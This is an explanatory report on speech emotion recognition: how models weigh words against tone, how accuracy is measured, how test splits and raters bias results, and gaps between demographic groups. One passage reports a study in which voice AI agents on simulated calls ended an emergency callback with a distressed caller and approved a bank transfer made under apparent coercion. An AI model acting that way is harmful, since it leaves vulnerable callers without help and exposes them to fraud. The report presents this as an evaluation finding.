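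The gain was large in English and small in German, as one would expect if the fine-tuned model had learned English words. The comparison is imperfect, because the German collection is much smaller and its recordings differ in other ways. The English figure may also be too high, because part of IEMOCAP is scripted, and Wagner and colleagues warn that a model can exploit lines that appear in both the training and test data.

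### How the model reacts to particular words

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also had the synthesiser read out invented comments about air travel, such as "That was an excellent flight", in the same flat voice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned model gave an average valence of 0.69 to comments with positive words, 0.57 to those with neutral words and 0.40 to those with negative words. Adding words such as "really" or "somewhat" made little difference.

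The model handled negation badly. Negating a positive comment lowered its average score to 0.51, which makes sense. But negating a negative comment, which should have raised its score, lowered it slightly, from 0.40 to 0.37. Negating a neutral comment lowered its score from 0.57 to 0.45, the only statistically significant change of the three. The model probably learned to associate negation itself with low valence, because clips with more negations tended to have somewhat lower valence ratings in the training data. If an agent gives good news by saying "you won't pay anything and you don't need to call back", such a model could score the sentence lower because of the negations.

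### Adding a transcript openly

Some systems use the words explicitly. Tzeng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learnt*, fine-tuned WavLM on the sound and RoBERTa, a text model, on the transcripts. They then joined the two sets of features and trained a small output section on them. The system's CCC for valence was 0.695, the best in a 2025 research challenge based on MSP-Podcast.

That figure isn't directly comparable with Wagner and colleagues' 0.638, because the challenge used a different, previously unreleased test set. The comparison is fairer on another of the challenge's test sets, where the system with transcripts scored 0.682 and the organisers' sound-only baseline scored 0.653. The transcript added only about 0.03, probably because the baseline was already using many of the words in the audio.

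### Asking an audio language model

Audio language models are a third way to get an emotion label. They combine a large language model, the software behind chatbots, with a component that converts sound into a form it can process. A developer can send one a recording and ask which emotion the speaker conveys, without training a model. But many of these models were trained on text first and audio later, so they may rely more on words than on tone.

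*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions that tests whether models recognise emotion from sound or only from words. In one part, speakers say emotionally neutral sentences in different emotional tones. In another, the words and tone agree. A third part uses sarcastic television clips in which they conflict, and a fourth uses only wordless sounds, such as laughter and sighs. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly when they received the audio without a transcript.

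| Audio only, % correct | Neutral words | Words and tone agree | Words and tone conflict | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 30.7 | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 22.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
| Random guessing | 12.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
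| Always giving the most common answer | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

On the sarcastic clips and the wordless sounds, every model did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer. With sarcasm, the models often chose "ridicule" or "frustration" whatever the correct label was, which suggests that they detected a clash between words and tone but couldn't identify the emotion behind it. Providing a transcript of the neutral sentences lowered some models' scores. Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0 to 19.8 per cent, although Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 41.7. Scores were modest even when words and tone agreed, so reliance on words can't explain every error. People also find some of the options, such as anger and frustration, hard to tell apart.

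Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, isolated the effect of words more strictly. They had three speech synthesisers each produce 104 sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, making 1,248 clips. They told four audio language models to judge the emotion by tone of voice alone.

Some of the sentences named an emotion, as in "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!" Because each sentence came in all four tones, a model that ignored tone and always gave the emotion named in the words would get the tone right in 25 per cent of these clips. The four models got it right in 25 to 29 per cent, and their answers matched the words in 80 to 100 per cent. Over the whole set, the strength of association between the models' answers and each cue, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 for tone and 0.65 for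 words.

Human listeners identified the intended tone in 39 to 62 per cent of the synthetic clips, depending on the synthesiser, compared with 71 per cent of real recordings. But a conventional emotion model that the researchers had fine-tuned on acted speech got about half of the emotion-naming clips right, so the tone was detectable.

The conventional approach is also vulnerable when words and tone conflict. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, made 378 synthetic clips in Chinese and English, and 12 people removed any in which the tone was unclear. In one, an employee says "I love it. Another spreadsheet." in a gloomy voice. A classifier built on HuBERT identified 80 per cent of emotions in a collection of acted speech but only 33 per cent in these clips. Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model, scored 86 per cent on RAVDESS, where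 the wording is the same for every emotion, but 33 per cent on these clips. These models could apparently use tone when the words were uninformative, but lost most of that ability when the words suggested a different emotion. Some of the drop may come from the use of synthetic voices.

Peng and colleagues' own model processes sound and words separately before combining them. It reached 59 per cent accuracy on the conflicting clips, a clear improvement, though it still got about two in five wrong.

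### Detecting tone and using it

A model can detect something about a voice without using it in its answer. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six audio language models recordings paired with text that contradicted the voice, for instance by stating the wrong gender for the speaker. On average, the models followed the text on 78 per cent of these items. In Qwen2-Audio, a simple classifier could recover the speaker's gender with perfect accuracy from the signals reaching the language model. When the researchers blocked part of the route by which the written claim influenced the answer in this model, the share of open-ended answers that followed the claim fell from 100 to 38 per cent.

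This detailed evidence concerns gender in one model, and emotion may work differently. But the behaviour matters for any product that gives a model both a call recording and its transcript, because the model may base its answer mostly on the transcript.

Newer commercial systems detect tone better than the LISTEN results suggest. In June 2026, *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou) tested OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. Three of the four usually answered correctly when asked directly whether a synthetic voice sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. A text model given only the words rarely did, so the three systems must have been using the sound.

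The same systems then acted as agents on simulated calls, where they based their decisions on the callers' words. All four ended an emergency callback with a crying caller who insisted that nothing was wrong, in all five runs each. They approved a bank transfer authorised in a frightened voice in 19 of 20 runs. When instructed not to rely on words alone if the voice suggested distress or coercion, they escalated most of the transfers but still ended the call with the crying caller in 19 of 20 runs.

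The experiment used only a few synthetic voices and strong, simple emotions, so it doesn't show how well these systems would rate the valence of an ordinary call. But it shows that a successful demonstration can mislead a buyer, because a system that correctly answers "does this caller sound upset?" may still ignore the caller's tone when it summarises the call or grades the agent.

### Checking a claim that a product reads tone

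A supplier's claim that its product ignores words is more believable for arousal than for valence, because arousal scores in the synthetic-speech tests depended almost entirely on the voice. For valence, a model that uses words can reach a CCC of 0.64 to 0.68 on English podcasts, while one that relies on tone probably reaches about 0.4. A supplier that reports high accuracy for valence and says its product ignores words should have to explain how it achieved both.

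The raters heard the words as well as the tone, so a model that responds to words may come closer to how a call sounded to a listener. That may suit a manager who wants to find calls that went badly, but it becomes a problem if the manager treats the score as a measure of the agent's manner. A coach might then tell a complaints agent to sound warmer when the low score came from the words the job requires.

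A model that relies on words also has the weaknesses of speech recognition. Kounadis-Bastian and colleagues warn that word-focused emotion models may treat some accents unfairly. If a model recognises a speaker's words less well, it loses much of the information behind its valence score, even if the speaker's tone is clear.

A buyer can use two sets of recordings to find out whether a valence score depends on words or tone, which a test can't show if the words and tone agree. In the first set, several people say the same neutral sentences in different tones, and a score based on tone should change. In the second, one flat voice reads good news, bad news and routine statements from the buyer's own call scripts, and a score based on tone should stay nearly the same. If the product uses an audio language model, the buyer should run both tests on the final score or summary that managers will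 see, with the supplier's usual instructions and any transcript included.

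## Measuring accuracy on new speakers and recordings

Developers test a model by comparing its output with raters' labels on clips it was not trained on. They usually divide a collection into a training set, a development set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for the final score. That score can be misleading because it depends on the formula used to calculate it, whose voices are in the test set, and which clips the testers kept.

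### Agreement on a scale

For valence and arousal, the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of labels + variance of predictions + (difference of means)²)

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Covariance is high when labels and predictions rise and fall together. Suppose raters label five clips 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a model predicts 3.5, 3.75, 4, 4.25 and 4.5. The correlation is 1, because the prediction rises by 0.25 each time the label rises by 1. The CCC is lower, because the predictions span only one point and the labels span four. The variances are 2 and 0.125, the covariance is 0.5 and both means are 4, so the CCC is 2 × 0.5 ÷ (2 + 0.125 + 0), or 0.47. If the model adds 1 to every prediction, the correlation stays at 1, but the squared difference of means adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and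 the CCC falls to 0.32.

*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes CCC as how close the points on a graph of predictions against labels lie to the 45-degree line. This makes it a good measure for anyone who takes the predicted scores at face value. For example, a manager who sees 3.5 for the first clip would think the speaker sounded almost neutral, when raters gave it a 2. For someone who only wants to rank the five clips, the CCC of 0.47 understates how good the predictions are.

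CCC can also make errors seem smaller than they are. Tzeng and colleagues' system reached 0.682 for valence on one podcast test set. The mean squared error equals (1 − CCC) multiplied by the denominator of CCC, and its square root gives a typical error of about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Giving every clip the average rating would give a typical error of about 1.0.

Most of the agreement came from separating broadly negative clips from broadly positive ones. Tzeng and colleagues split the clips by label and found a CCC of 0.45 for clips rated between 3 and 5, 0.20 for those rated 5 or more, and 0.06 for those rated below 3. CCC tends to fall when labels cover a narrow range, but a CCC of 0.06 is no basis for using the score to decide which of two negative-sounding agents sounds worse.

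### Agreement on categories

When a model chooses between categories, plain accuracy flatters it if most clips are neutral. Suppose 80 of 100 clips are neutral, 10 are angry and 10 are happy. A model that always answers "neutral" is 80 per cent accurate and never detects an emotion. Macro-F1 exposes this by scoring each category separately:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The macro-F1 is the average of these scores, with every category counting equally. The model that always answers "neutral" gets 0.89 for neutral and 0 for the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.30. A model that correctly identifies 64 neutral clips, 6 angry ones and 6 happy ones has an accuracy of 76 per cent. With 4 misses and, say, 10 false alarms for anger, its F1 for that category is 0.46. If it does equally well on happiness, its macro-F1 is 0.60, twice that of the always-neutral model, even though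 its accuracy is lower.

Tzeng and colleagues trained two versions of a system with different penalties for errors. Both had a macro-F1 of 0.338, but one was 49 per cent accurate and the other 59 per cent. A supplier quoting only accuracy could make the second look much better.

Results also depend on how common each emotion is in the test. The speech model in Härm and Alumäe's *TalTech Systems for the Odyssey 2024 Emotion Recognition Challenge* favoured "neutral" because most of its training clips were neutral. They corrected this by dividing the probability it gave each emotion by that emotion's share of the training data, then rescaling. This raised its macro-F1 from 0.169 to 0.297 on a set with equal numbers of each emotion. The same correction helped their two text models on the balanced set but made them slightly worse on the ordinary, mostly neutral mix. A model tuned for a balanced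 test may therefore need retuning before it scores ordinary calls.

### Testing on new voices

In a speaker-independent test, nobody in the test set appears in the training set. Splitting the clips at random instead puts the same voices in both sets. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) reports that half of earlier studies using IEMOCAP, the collection of acted dialogues with ten speakers, split the clips at random. Separating individual speakers is not enough for dialogues, because a clip of one speaker often contains some of their partner's speech. *EMO-SUPERB* therefore keeps both partners in the same set.

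In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) measured how much random splitting inflates results. They trained seven models from five published papers twice with the same settings, once with the same speakers in the training and test data and once with the test speakers held out of training. The table gives results for three of the models on acted collections, including SAVEE, an English collection with only four speakers.

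| Accuracy, %, shared voices → new voices | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 with a small trained output section | 85 → 71 | 97 → 90 | 84 → 59 |
| Recurrent network trained from scratch | 74 → 52 | 79 → 60 | 64 → 33 |
| Convolutional network trained from scratch, with altered copies of clips | 85 → 37 | 93 → 55 | 88 → 25 |
| Random guessing | 12.5 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

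Accuracy fell by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points across the seven models. The largest drops also seem to reflect altered copies of training clips in the shared-voice test. Developers often make such copies to get more training data, by changing a clip's pitch or speed or adding noise. For four of the models, the copies seem to have been made before the clips were split into training and test sets. The other three models lost between 6.9 and 31.4 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of shared voices.

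Baah-Mensah and Owusu go too far in concluding that most published performance on acted speech comes from recognising speakers. Every actor in these collections performs every emotion, so knowing who is speaking doesn't reveal the emotion. The models more likely learned how each actor sounds when angry or sad, which is little help with anyone else. Some of the drop in accuracy on new speakers may also come from having fewer voices to learn from. In SAVEE, holding out one speaker for testing and another for development leaves two for training.

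*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) made a similar comparison for detecting depression from speech, keeping the amount of data constant. Accuracy still fell substantially on new speakers. The shortcut is more direct in this task, because a model that recognises a voice can output the diagnosis it learned for that person.

The pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 model performed best on new voices, perhaps because its pre-training data included so many speakers. Its accuracy still varied from person to person. On SAVEE, where each round tested one speaker, it averaged 59 per cent with a standard deviation of 11 points. An average over speakers is therefore a poor guide to how well the system works for a particular employee, and the errors may also differ between groups.

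Preparing the audio can also leak information about test speakers. The original study of this wav2vec 2.0 model reported 75.7 per cent accuracy on RAVDESS, and 84.3 per cent when it adjusted each speaker's features using that speaker's own recordings, including the test clips. A company could make a similar adjustment for agents, whose past calls it holds, but not for a customer calling for the first time. The gain might also be smaller in practice, because every speaker in RAVDESS recorded a wide mix of emotions.

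New sentences also make the task harder. Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, found that models did worse on sentences that were not in the training data than on speakers who were not in it. Real callers rarely repeat a set sentence, so a test on acted speech that uses the same script as the training data is easier than a real call, even when all the speakers are new.

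### From acted speech to podcasts

*VoxEmo* compares acted and natural speech using the same method. Its better model, a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, averaged a macro-F1 of 0.66 on 28 acted collections and 0.40 on seven natural ones. It scored 0.91 on CREMA-D but below 0.40 on MSP-Podcast. The collections differ in how many emotions they include, and a few of the acted ones have only one or two speakers, so their tests share voices with the training data. Even so, the gap is wide enough to justify caution about an accuracy figure above 90 per cent that comes only from acted clips.

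Two public challenges give a better idea of what the best systems can do with natural speech. Both used MSP-Podcast, kept the test speakers out of the training data and withheld the test labels from the teams. One task was to choose between eight categories (anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust and neutral), and the other was to predict valence, arousal and dominance. Goncalves, Salman and colleagues (2024), in *Odyssey 2024*, describe the earlier challenge, which had 187 test speakers. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* describes the later one, which had 93 teams and 400 test clips for each emotion.

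| | 2024 challenge | 2025 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Test clips | 2,347 | 3,200 |
| Best macro-F1, eight categories (guessing: 0.125) | 0.357 | 0.432 |
| Best average CCC over valence, arousal and dominance | 0.533 | 0.608 |
| Organisers' baseline, average CCC | 0.533 | 0.580 |

In 2024, no team beat the organisers' baseline on average CCC. Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) won the 2025 category task with the system described in *MEDUSA*, which combined 14 models, most of them using both sound and an automatic transcript. It labelled 43 per cent of clips correctly, more than three times the chance level. Simpler systems came close. Feng and colleagues report that a single system with a macro-F1 just above 0.4 did better than 95 per cent of submissions.

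*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues) describes the system with the best average CCC, which combined two models. Some of the improvement since 2024 may come from the change in test clips and the larger training set rather than from technical progress. The baseline's average CCC rose from 0.533 to 0.580 even though the baselines in both years used WavLM.

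The 2025 baseline scored slightly higher on valence (0.639) than on arousal (0.623), which reverses the older pattern, probably because newer models pick up words. It scored lowest on dominance (0.478).

Results from October 2026 are similar. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.383 from sound alone, and 0.402 for an earlier version that also received a transcript. The valence CCC was 0.735. These figures come from MSP-Podcast development clips, so they don't show an advance on the 2025 winners. The sound-only result, from 3,113 clips, has a 95 per cent interval of 0.353 to 0.412. The top two teams in 2024 were 0.003 apart, on fewer clips, so their order gives a buyer almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

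Bellver-Soler and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities that models assign to each emotion matched the listeners' votes. They tested six audio language models without further training, and all six did worse than a baseline that always gave each emotion its overall share of the votes. A confidence figure on a dashboard therefore needs to be tested separately, even if the emotion labels beside it are reasonably accurate.

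### Why a score falls between development and test

The 2024 baseline model for valence had a CCC of 0.709 on the development set and 0.607 on the test set, according to its model page on Hugging Face. Neither set included speakers from the training data.

One reason for such drops is that developers may try dozens of versions and keep the one that scores best on the development set. That score will partly reflect luck with those particular clips. The mix of emotions also differed, with roughly equal numbers of each in the test set but largely neutral and happy clips in the development set.

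Härm and Alumäe's valence results help to separate these causes. They built a balanced development set to match the test set, but their CCC still fell from 0.677 to 0.636. They had used the development clips to decide how much weight to give to sound and to text. Liu, Gu and colleagues, in *Interactive Fusion of Multi-View Speech Embeddings via Pretrained Large-Scale Speech Models*, also tuned weights on development clips, but did not balance the clips. Their valence score fell from 0.714 to 0.671 and their dominance score from 0.622 to 0.491. Both kinds of drop can also happen when a company installs a product. If a buyer compares five products on the same hundred calls and picks the winner, the winner's score will probably be too high, and the buyer would have to test that product on new calls to find out by how much.

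### Other collections, poor lines and repeated recordings

Even a strict test on MSP-Podcast both trains and tests models on podcasts. Testing on a different collection changes the type of speech, the equipment and the raters at once. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* trained models on podcasts and tested them on another English collection, MSP-IMPROV, with four emotions. Macro-F1 was between 0.44 and 0.52 on most versions of the test, but below 0.30 on clips where apparently no label had a majority.

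Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested their model on 21 speech collections, in 13 languages, that it had not trained on. Its average macro-F1 was 0.433, compared with 0.172 for chance. Most of these collections are acted, and leaving acted speech out of the training data lowered the average from 0.440 to 0.362 for a slightly different version of the model.

A rival model, emotion2vec+, scored 0.667 on the same 21 collections, but its developers had fine-tuned it on a benchmark containing 17 of them. On the other four, the two models had similar scores. Buyers may find it hard to tell whether a model has been trained on the collections used to test it. *VoxEmo* notes that the training data for Audio Flamingo 3 includes two well-known emotion collections, and that the makers of Qwen2-Audio haven't disclosed theirs. Recordings from the buyer's own calls are safer test material, provided the supplier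 has never had them.

Noise masks details of the voice, and Liu and colleagues warn that it also leads to faulty transcripts, which mislead any model that uses the words. Developers can prepare a model by adding noise and artificial room echo to its training clips, as Härm and Alumäe did. Developers can also train one model to clean up the speech and recognise emotion together. An abstract in the US National Science Foundation's repository reports that this improved macro-F1 by 3.7 per cent over the original baseline when the noise was as powerful as the speech. That is a modest gain under severe conditions, and it doesn't measure how much the noise had reduced accuracy.

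Telephone and internet calls also compress speech, which discards part of the sound. In *OpenACE* (2024), listeners rated the quality of emotional speech after several methods had compressed it to 16 kilobits per second, and the quality differed significantly between emotions. Compression might therefore reduce accuracy more for some emotions than for others, but these ratings measure sound quality, not how well the emotion can be recognised. *AffectCodec* (2026) measures the effect more directly, as the percentage by which a model's F1 falls after compression. A drop from 0.40 to 0.30, for example, is a loss of 25 per cent. A company could run the same test by playing a set of labelled clips through its own headsets and telephone system.

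Neither challenge shows whether one person would get the same score twice, because every test clip is a single recording. To find out, a company could have agents read a short script the same way on different days, then calculate the CCC between the agents' first and second scores. Playing one recording through two headsets would show how much of any difference came from the equipment.

Averaging over many calls reduces random errors but not errors that are the same on every call. If the typical error on a call is 0.8 of a point and the errors are random, the average over 100 calls will have a typical error of about 0.08. But if a cheap headset or an unusual voice lowers every score by half a point, the average will be half a point too low however many calls it includes.

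Audio language models' results also vary with the wording of their instructions. *VoxEmo* tested Qwen2-Audio without fine-tuning, using five versions of the instructions. The best and worst versions differed by more than 20 points of macro-F1, out of 100, on 11 of the 35 collections, and by 49 points on one of them. An update to a product's hidden instructions could therefore change people's scores even if their speech stayed the same.

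### The limit set by the raters

A model's score also depends on how consistent the labels are. Even a perfect model would disagree to some extent with the average of only five raters. If raters make independent errors, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average:

reliability = 5 × alpha ÷ (1 + 4 × alpha)

In MSP-Podcast, Krippendorff's alpha for valence is 0.508 overall and 0.228 for podcasts chosen without emotion models, which gives reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.60. A model that exactly predicted the average rating from an unlimited number of similar listeners would reach a CCC of 2 × reliability ÷ (1 + reliability), which is 0.91 for the whole corpus and 0.75 for the podcasts chosen without emotion models.

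These ceilings are approximate, because raters who trained together may share habits, and a model that learns those habits can exceed the ceiling. Even so, the best valence results so far leave room for improvement on emotional podcast clips. On ordinary, unselected speech, five ratings per clip are too few to tell a good model from an excellent one. Using 20 raters per clip would raise the ceiling to about 0.92. If a supplier reports a valence CCC of 0.9 on everyday calls with five raters per call, the buyer should ask how the supplier chose the calls and whether the raters worked independently.

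## Checking for differences between speakers and demographic groups

A model can be accurate on average and still work badly for some of the people it scores. A group gap is the difference in accuracy or error rate between two groups of speakers, such as women and men. Most published tests are for gender gaps, partly because, as Wagner and colleagues point out, few datasets of emotional speech include enough information about their speakers to test for others.

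### Why a model may suit some voices better than others

Suppose one speaker has a resting pitch of 110 hertz and another 210 hertz, and both raise their pitch by four semitones when annoyed. A semitone is a fixed ratio of about 1.06, so four semitones multiply the pitch by about 1.26. The lower voice rises by about 29 hertz and the higher one by about 55 hertz. Listeners hear the two rises as equal, but in a model that uses hertz, the higher voice's rise is nearly twice as large.

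Measuring pitch in semitones makes a rise in pitch comparable between speakers, but it doesn't correct for differences in their normal pitch. A pitch of 139 hertz could come from an annoyed person who normally speaks at 110 hertz, or from a calm person who normally speaks at 139. To distinguish them, the software needs a sample of the person's neutral speech. A single job interview doesn't provide one, because the applicant may be nervous from the first word.

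High voices also give the software less information. A voice has energy at multiples of its pitch, so the 110-hertz speaker produces nine peaks below 1,000 hertz and the 210-hertz speaker only four. With fewer peaks, the outline of the spectrum is harder to trace. Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues (2019), in *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition*, suggest that MFCCs, the features that describe this outline, may therefore suit low voices better. They add that engineers developed early methods of speech analysis mainly with men's voices in mind. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* cites evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's, which may add to the problem.

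An older voice may be hoarse or unsteady even in neutral speech, which raises jitter and shimmer, and a model may have learned to associate both with emotion. Dialects differ in their ordinary melody, which raters can mistake for emotion, and in pronunciation, which affects how well software recognises the words. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, cite an audit of five commercial speech recognisers whose word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Valence models that rely on words may share this weakness, though the audit didn't test emotion recognition.

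Unequal training data can cause a gap in accuracy between groups even when their voices are equally easy to read. In the simplest case, one group has too few clips for the model to learn from. A less obvious cause is a shortcut, which *CO-VADA* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with happiness. If women speak most of the happy clips, a model can reduce its training errors by treating a feminine voice as a sign of happiness. It will then tend to miss happiness in men and to find it in women who are speaking neutrally. The shortcut would also raise the model's score on a test set with the same imbalance.

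### Measuring a gap

For scores such as valence, researchers usually compare the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) between groups. Wagner and colleagues subtract the men's CCC from the women's, so a positive result means that the model's scores match the raters' scores better when the speaker is a woman.

Two groups can have the same CCC and still not receive equally fair scores. Suppose raters label five clips from men and five from women 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The model's predictions are half a point too high for every man and half a point too low for every woman. The CCC is 0.94 in both groups, yet a man scores one point higher than a woman who sounded just as positive to the raters. A tester should therefore also compare the groups' average errors, keeping the plus or minus sign.

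For categories, the two most common standards are equalised odds and demographic parity. Equalised odds applies to clips that raters labelled the same way, and requires the model to be equally likely to give them a particular label whichever group the speaker belongs to:

P(model's label | raters' label, group) = P(model's label | raters' label)

Equalised odds requires an "angry" flag to have the same hit rate (the share of clips rated angry that the model flags) and the same false-alarm rate (the share of other clips that it flags) for every group. Some studies check only the hit rate, a weaker standard called equal opportunity. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group's clips, regardless of how raters labelled them.

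These standards can disagree, as in this invented example of 100 calls from men and 100 from women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that raters label angry | 50 | 20 |
| Angry calls that the model flags | 40 | 16 |
| Other calls that the model flags | 5 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all calls flagged | 45% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 88% |
| F1 for anger | 0.84 | 0.73 |

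The model meets equalised odds but fails demographic parity. Its accuracy is slightly higher for women, but its F1 score is higher for men. One in nine of the flags for men is wrong, compared with one in three for women. If the developer lowered the threshold for women until the model flagged 45 of their calls, the same number as for men, at least 25 of those flags would be wrong.

Equalised odds is the better check on whether a model copies its raters equally well for everyone. But if the raters hear anger in ordinary speech in some dialect, a model that copies them can meet equalised odds perfectly. If the model failed demographic parity, that would at least prompt someone to ask why it flags those speakers so often.

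These comparisons all need enough speakers. In the test of wav2vec 2.0 on SAVEE, described earlier, accuracy varied between new speakers with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With that much variation, the difference in accuracy between five men and five women would have a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. With 45 people in each group, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. Adding thousands of clips from the same ten people would hardly reduce this error.

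### Gaps between women and men

Gorrostieta and colleagues, at the company Cogito, found a large gap between men and women in how accurately a network predicted arousal on an early release of MSP-Podcast. They were interested in call-centre audio, so they reduced the recordings to 8,000 samples a second before training the network on MFCCs. Its CCC for arousal was 0.684 over the whole test set, but 0.234 lower for women than for men. Women spoke only 18 per cent of the 15,132 training clips, which the researchers consider a likely cause.

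Four years later, Wagner and colleagues found much smaller gaps with a later release, using 12,902 test clips from 30 women and 30 men. They averaged the difference in CCC over MSP-Podcast and two other collections, and over all the scales they tested. For seven pre-trained models, the average gap was between 0.007 and 0.029 in women's favour. Averaging slightly understates the gaps, because most models did a little worse for women on arousal in the podcasts and a little better in IEMOCAP, and these differences partly cancel out. An older type of network without pre-training had an average gap of 0.043 in men's favour. That is also far below 0.234, so pre-training can't be the only reason for the improvement. More balanced training data and different test speakers may both have helped.

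The gap between groups can be much larger for a single emotion than it is overall. *Emo-bias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained 96 models, one for each combination of 16 speech representations and six speech collections. Women's macro-F1 was usually slightly higher than men's. But on BIIC-Podcast, a collection of podcasts in Taiwanese Mandarin, women's F1 was about 25 points lower than men's for neutral speech and about 29 points higher for happiness. On MSP-Podcast, both of these gaps were small, and the largest gap in women's favour was for anger.

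The pattern depended more on the collection than on the model. Lin, Wu and colleagues compared the F1 gap for each emotion with how much more often that emotion occurred in women's training clips than in men's. The correlation was between 0.62 and 0.96 on CREMA-D, depending on the model, and between 0.22 and 0.62 on the two podcast collections. This fits the idea of a shortcut, but the F1 formula is a simpler explanation for part of it. As the invented example shows, F1 is higher where an emotion is more common, even if the model has the same hit and false-alarm rates for everyone. If the women in the Mandarin podcasts sounded happy more often than the men, some of the 29 points comes from the formula. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would show how much.

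A gap may also appear only when a model is used on new recordings. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) investigates this with about 68,000 clips from MSP-Podcast and BIIC-Podcast. According to Lin, Chou and Lee's summary of it in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), models that seemed fair on the collection they were trained on could show significant gender gaps on another. A supplier's fairness test on podcasts is therefore weak evidence of how fair the model will be on a buyer's calls.

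Audio language models also show differences between groups. In *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition*, D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2-Audio to classify emotions without training it further. The table gives the average difference between women and men across emotions, in percentage points.

| Collection | Speakers tested | Gap in how often the model gives a label | Gap in hit rate |
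|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| RAVDESS | 24 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| IEMOCAP | 10 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| MELD, from the television series *Friends* | 6 | 4.9 | 9.9 |

The model looks quite fair on three of the four by demographic parity, but its hit rates differ more. These are absolute differences, so chance alone would make them greater than zero, especially with six or ten speakers.

D'Asaro and colleagues base their main conclusion on a third measure, the gap in overall accuracy, which they put at 46.6 points for RAVDESS. That figure is probably either wrong or calculated differently. Men and women in RAVDESS recorded the same mix of emotions, so overall accuracy is close to the average of the hit rates. The accuracy gap therefore can't be much larger than the average hit-rate gap, which was 12.4 points.

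In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested five speech language models on television dialogue in English, with matching speech in Japanese and German. They measured each model's gender gap as the average of its gaps in hit rate, false-alarm rate, F1 and accuracy. With sound alone, Voxtral-Mini's gap was 7.0 points in English and 3.2 in Japanese. Adding a transcript for OpenAI's gpt4o-mini-audio lowered its English gap from 6.0 to 4.2 points but raised its German gap from 3.7 to 6.0. Ultravox had the smallest overall gap from sound alone, at 1.9 points, but it was also the least accurate of the five, and a model that recognises few emotions correctly for any group can easily have a small gap.

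Newer commercial systems seem to recognise expressive styles better in female voices, at least in synthetic speech. Shamsaie and Modarressi report that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 was 71 per cent accurate for female voices and 65 per cent for male voices, and that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was 73 and 68 per cent accurate. All the voices came from one speech synthesiser, so part of the difference may come from how well it conveys emotion in each voice.

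Taken together, the studies don't show that these systems consistently favour men or women. Which sex they favour varies with the emotion, the collection of recordings and the model, so a buyer needs results for the specific product and output that managers will use.

### Race, ethnicity and age

There is much less evidence on race and age, and three of the main studies use the same 91 actors. Those actors come from CREMA-D, a dataset that is unusual in including each speaker's race, ethnicity and age.

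Lin, Chou and Lee fine-tuned WavLM on CREMA-D and compared hit rates between Caucasian, African American and Asian actors, and between those aged 20 to 35, 36 to 49 and 50 to 75. They squared the gap for each emotion, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gave 0.183 for race and 0.153 for age. These figures should be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers had deliberately unbalanced the training data, leaving about 20 clips from one gender for every clip from the other in each emotion. Squaring also makes random differences look like gaps. A model that guessed at random still had a gender gap of 0.060 by this measure, and smaller groups would probably have larger gaps by chance. The study used five test folds, each of which would have about 18 actors, so some racial groups must have contained only a handful of people.

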